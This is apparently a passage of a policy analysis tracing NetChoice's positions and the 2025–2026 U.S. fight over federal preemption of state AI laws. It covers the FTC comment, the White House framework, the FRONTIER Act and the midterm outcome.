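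The comments did not divide neatly between supporters and opponents of regulation. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argued in a joint comment that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that it could not preempt laws that Congress had left alone. The libertarian Cato Institute shared the FTC's worry about free speech under state laws but urged the commission to use Section 5 with restraint. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, agreed with the FTC that Section 5 has no exemption for AI, and cited past cases against companies that misrepresented what their AI products could do. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a comment for 21 attorneys general, including those of Colorado and Minnesota, the defendants in xAI's two suits.

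### What NetChoice told the FTC

NetChoice (2026) filed its own comment on 31 July, signed by Hedger. He quoted the association's praise for the December 2025 order and said he wanted to strengthen the administration's position. He then argued against the legal theory that the order had told the FTC to adopt.

Hedger first argued that the statement would not be law. It sets out how the commission plans to use its discretion, and collecting comments on it does not make it a binding rule. Section 5 has no express preemption provision. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, so courts will not defer to the FTC's view of its own authority. A company that relied on the statement when a state sued it "would find itself without a viable defense". Hedger also noted that the Justice Department had not argued preemption against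 Colorado. He described its claims there as resting on the First and Fourteenth Amendments, although the department named only equal protection, which is part of the Fourteenth, in its announcement.

This is a good legal argument, but it is hard to reconcile with NetChoice's December 2025 statement that the order "would preempt overly burdensome state rules". Hedger had asked for a federal framework all along, and that goal had not changed. By July, though, companies had to decide whether to obey Colorado or the FTC, and a loose use of "preempt" could cost them money. Hedger warned that a firm could face federal scrutiny for conduct that a state requires, and state penalties if it stops.

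Hedger applied the First Amendment to the FTC as strictly as to the states. If ranking and refining outputs is protected editorial activity, as NetChoice reads *Moody*, a federal official who punishes a company for its "ideological objectives" is judging speech just as a Colorado official would. He feared that the federal government would become "a 51st jurisdiction of competing interests". He also thought accuracy made a poor legal standard because some questions, such as how the universe began, have no settled answer. He therefore wanted Section 5 to apply only where a system claims to state facts and people would reasonably rely on them.

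The order referred to AI models, but the FTC wrote about "AI companies", which covers both the developer that trains a model and the deployer that builds a product on it. In the comment, Hedger asked that the duty to inform consumers fall on whichever firm puts the product in front of them. In his example, a developer may never learn that a start-up has used its model in a customer-service assistant, and it cannot put a notice on the start-up's screen. He also asked that no firm be held responsible for changes another firm made without its knowledge. This approach is sensible as far as it goes, but it places the duty to inform consumers on the start-up and removes it from developers such as OpenAI and Google, both NetChoice members. The start-up would also depend on the developer's technical documents to know what to disclose.

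Hedger also asked for two safe harbours, or conduct that the FTC would promise not to treat as deceptive. One would protect good-faith safety measures. The draft excuses a model's accidental factual mistakes, but it could expose a company to a deception claim if the company advertised its model as accurate without disclosing that it deliberately refuses to help with cyberattacks. Hedger wanted to widen the draft's existing cybersecurity exception to cover harm prevention generally.

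The other safe harbour would protect companies that openly follow a state law. Hedger reasoned that consumers in a state with a public rule on AI outputs expect companies to obey it, so obeying it does not mislead them. This argument undermines the FTC's theory more than his procedural points do, though he may not have intended that. If following the state law is not deceptive, the law does not conflict with Section 5, so Section 5 does not preempt it. Colorado could make the same argument in court.

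Hedger wanted the FTC to work with the AI Litigation Task Force to identify conflicting laws in advance, and to rule out punishing past conduct. He did not ask the commission to drop the statement. He put more hope in Section 6(f) of the FTC Act, which lets the commission study business practices and recommend legislation. A report under that section could list conflicting state requirements, document what they cost developers, and propose a federal standard with an express preemption clause for Congress to enact.

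## Political reactions and the return to Congress

Several other supporters of the December 2025 order had said in their first statements that it could only be a stopgap. NetChoice took a similar position later, when Hedger asked for a statute with an express preemption clause.

### Supporters who still wanted a statute

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended Trump on the day he signed. Its spokesman, Jordan Crenshaw, added that it was "essential that Congress act" because business needed a lasting policy. The free-market R Street Institute agreed, and described the order more accurately than NetChoice had. The institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* explained that the order "is not one single rule for AI" and that states could still pass and enforce general laws on matters such as consumer protection and civil rights. It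 called the order a partial guardrail until Congress acted, and warned federal agencies not to use the order to claim powers that Congress had not clearly given them.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation, liked the order's aim but disliked many of its methods. In its *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025), published the day after the order, analyst Juan Londoño welcomed a task force that would sue over unlawful state rules, but urged the administration not to stretch the dormant Commerce Clause to challenge lawful ones. He called the funding conditions "a worrisome weaponization of federal grants". He also thought that letting the FTC rule on "truthful outputs" could threaten free speech. NetChoice did not raise that objection until its FTC comment in July 2026.

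### Opponents, and a split among Republicans

California had the most to lose, since it had passed more AI laws than any other state. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) put its potential broadband funding at $1.8 billion, though the state had already committed much of that to specific projects. Governor Newsom said the order would give the administration "sole control over AI's implementation" and would "mean no AI safeguards", according to Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States’ Regulatory Efforts*. He overstated the order's effect, as NetChoice did in claiming it would preempt state rules, since California's safeguards stayed in force. In the same article, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union made the narrower objection that a president cannot change the conditions on federal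 grants after states have received them.

On 26 November 2025, while the order was still a leaked draft, dozens of House Democrats wrote to congressional leaders opposing both the draft and the moratorium then proposed for the defence bill. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), they argued that the federal government should not freeze state safeguards when it had no meaningful protections of its own. They noted that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium that summer. The letter also quoted two NetChoice members speaking well of California's frontier AI law, SB 53. OpenAI saw in it a "path toward harmonization" with federal rules, and Meta called it "a positive step". Neither statement sounds like a complaint about regulatory burden, though companies have reasons to be polite about a law they must obey.

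The Democrats cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults, including 79 percent of Republicans and independents, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. This supports regulation in general more than state regulation, because the figure does not show who people think should write the rules.

Republicans were divided. Cruz backed the president, but Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had written in November that blocking state laws would be "a subsidy to Big Tech" and would let technology companies "run wild", as StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) reported. His objection had little to do with whether the president or Congress blocked the laws, so moving the effort to Congress would not address it.

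### NetChoice's case for waiting

NetChoice joined a new request to Congress when Amy Bos signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 28 January 2026 from more than 40 organisations, including R Street and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. The signatories asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it worked on a national framework. Existing laws would continue to apply in the meantime. They did not specify which state laws they meant, how long the preemption should last or what federal rules should follow.

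NetChoice had accepted the same sequence in 2025. That sequence would give companies less reason to press for a federal statute once the state laws were gone. A fixed end date would reduce this problem, because the states could then resume regulating, but the letter did not propose one.

NetChoice also used the December 2025 order to argue against new state laws. On 3 March NetChoice (2026) submitted testimony by Hedger against Connecticut's SB 5, a bill covering companion chatbots, automated hiring decisions and frontier models. Hedger named the AI Litigation Task Force and the Commerce Department's evaluation of onerous laws, neither of which NetChoice had mentioned in December. He warned that Connecticut would waste money on its new rules if Congress preempted them or the task force sued. "Prudence counsels waiting," he wrote. The order might therefore discourage legislatures from passing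 AI laws, even though it could not void them.

The argument depended on the federal government doing what Trump had directed. The department's evaluation was due eight days later but did not arrive. A state that waited would leave its residents without the protections its legislators thought they needed, and nobody could estimate for how long.

Hedger had better arguments about the text of the bill. One clause would have kept companion chatbots from minors if it was reasonably foreseeable that the chatbots were "capable of" putting a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy or the user's safety. Almost any chatbot is capable of flattering someone, so a company could not easily tell whether its product was legal. Hedger was less careful about the patchwork of state laws. He wrote that many duties in Connecticut, Colorado, Texas and California "directly conflict", but gave no example of two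 that a company could not obey at once.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, on 7 May to veto the bill. He might have been receptive, because his administration had worried about a patchwork of state rules the year before. However, he signed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

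### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March the White House published the legislative recommendation that the December 2025 order had called for, in the form of a four-page framework rather than a bill. The White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave states free to enforce laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, decide where data centres may be built, and set rules for their own use of AI. The order had not listed fraud or consumer protection among its exceptions.

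The framework did not include the wording that would determine how much this would leave to the states. Colorado's new act, for instance, requires businesses to tell people about automated decisions, which a court could consider either consumer protection or an undue burden.

Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the framework also proposed that Congress let courts decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is legal, consider protecting people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice and likeness, shield households from the electricity costs of data centres, and stop federal officials from pressing AI companies to censor speech.

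Republican leaders in the House welcomed the framework. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said it "identifies key areas to address", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Other Democrats were harsher, and on the same day a group of them from both chambers announced a bill to repeal the December 2025 order. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the framework hollow and said it would preempt "all state laws and rules dealing with AI". His claim about preemption ignored the framework's exceptions, but he had a point about its hollowness, because it was much firmer about limiting state rules than about what AI companies would have to do.

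NetChoice praised the framework with one reservation. In *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*, Hedger called the framework "a positive step forward" but said that "the devil is in the details" on age assurance (checking or estimating a user's age). He warned against "ID mandates", which he said would endanger privacy and block access to lawful speech. NetChoice had spent years suing states over such requirements, and a federal requirement would apply in all 50 states.

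### A warning about future presidents

Trump signed another AI order, this one on security, at the start of June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asked developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review. NetChoice trusted Trump to keep the scheme light, but Hedger feared that "future administrations won't honor his vision" and that the review might not stay voluntary. He asked for more safeguards or a national framework from Congress.

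The same reasoning applies to the December 2025 order, though NetChoice did not say so when it applauded the order. A later president could keep the task force and the grant conditions but redefine "onerous" and use them against states whose AI rules that president considered too lenient. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance raised a similar concern about the grants in December, citing past administrations that had used federal money to push their own policies. A statute would be harder for one president to redirect, which is a good reason for NetChoice to want one.

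### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers would face federal transparency and audit requirements. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the draft. One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that states could still protect children.

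Trahan had signed the House Democrats' letter in November. That letter objected to blocking state AI laws without federal protections and offered to work on federal legislation, so her new position was less of a reversal than it appeared. Her draft offered some protections, but her critics doubted that they justified restricting the states.

On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that they feared being unable to respond as AI advanced quickly. Two days later more than 130 unions, consumer groups and other organisations rejected the bill in a letter that Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced. They described it as a ban on states regulating AI, which is broader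 than a ban on regulating how developers build models. But rules about AI products are hard to separate from rules about building models. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm governs a product, yet a developer may have to retrain the model to comply.

NetChoice applauded the draft. Hedger liked the single standard, the planned study of government censorship, and the decision to punish people who misuse AI "rather than imposing unfair liability on platforms or developers". He objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing duties that might expose trade secrets. The audits and data-sharing duties were among the safeguards that Trahan was offering in exchange for preemption. If Congress removed them at NetChoice's request, the bill would look more like the moratorium that the Senate had rejected, and Democrats would have less reason to vote for it.

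### An offer to trade preemption for online safety laws

The White House was negotiating a separate deal with Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 June that the deal would pair preemption of state AI laws with age verification, the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorised digital copies of themselves. KOSA would give online platforms a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to children. These measures addressed Blackburn's earlier objection that a moratorium would leave musicians and children unprotected.

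The package suited NetChoice much less well. It would have given NetChoice the preemption it wanted, but also national versions of rules that it fights in court. NetChoice has long opposed KOSA, and in a statement on a rival House bill it called the Senate's approach a "disastrous censorship regime".

NetChoice does not seem to have taken a public position on the offer. In March, Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, cited a Roll Call report in which Bos acknowledged talk of using a children's package to get preemption "across the finish line". Tech Oversight presented this as evidence that the companies were behind the plan. Bos's comment shows that NetChoice knew of such discussions, but not that it would accept KOSA. NetChoice could also have hoped to get the safety rules struck down on First Amendment grounds while the preemption clause survived.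 That would have worked only if a court treated the two as separable.

Some of NetChoice's allies rejected the trade outright. The James Madison Institute, whose president had signed the January letter alongside Bos, argued that the safety rules would restrict what Americans can say online, which would make winning preemption this way "a Pyrrhic victory". *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children’s Safety* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objected to combining the issues at all. Some conservatives worried instead about the preemption half of the deal. One unnamed conservative leader, quoted in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), shared those reservations but called the deal the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of the populist revolt against AI.

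The House and Senate diverged further on 29 June, when the House passed its own children's package, the KIDS Act, without KOSA's duty of care. Blackburn and her Democratic co-author, Richard Blumenthal, called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). The House bill also had a preemption clause, but the dispute over it concerned lawsuits against social media companies for harmful design. Cantwell said the Senate was "not interested in having these cases preempted", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Blumenthal wanted no preemption in the package.

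NetChoice also opposed the House version, the milder of the two children's bills, predicting that it would face the same First Amendment challenges as similar laws. That version was already too weak for the senators whose votes the trade needed. By late September the Senate was in its last week before the elections, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass by then was a relatively toothless one on electricity costs.

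### The FRONTIER Act and the November elections

Obernolte and Trahan had meanwhile narrowed their proposal. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models, using the same computing threshold as California's law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) says the act would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. The act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

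The narrower clause won over at least one opponent of the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, saw an improvement but still objected to the preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

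The bill would do little about the patchwork of state laws that NetChoice describes. Hedger's usual example is a start-up facing 50 sets of rules, but one of the bill's sponsors, Scott Franklin of Florida, said it focused on "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. State laws on hiring software or companion chatbots would mostly remain. The preemption clause would most clearly benefit the largest developers, some of which belong to NetChoice, and they would face federal audits in return.

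On 3 November Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte.

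Trahan moved first, releasing a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The bill now uses "floor preemption", which means that federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. She has not yet published the full text. In July she had promised developers "a single, clear national standard", but under this version a company would have to meet the federal rules and also any stricter ones in California, New York or Illinois. It would gain some uniformity only if states decided that the federal rules were enough. NetChoice had praised the June draft for creating one federal standard, so it seems unlikely to welcome this version.

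The industry's remaining arguments are mostly economic. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Its size depends on how much state laws slow adoption, which is disputed.

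Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Londoño (2026), who now writes for the Cato Institute, saw this as an opening for light regulation. He argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Democrats who want stricter rules will have to write something the president can accept. That may be too hopeful, since Democrats could pass nothing and let the states keep regulating AI. The old Congress ends in early January 2027, and any preemption bill it has not passed by then will lapse.
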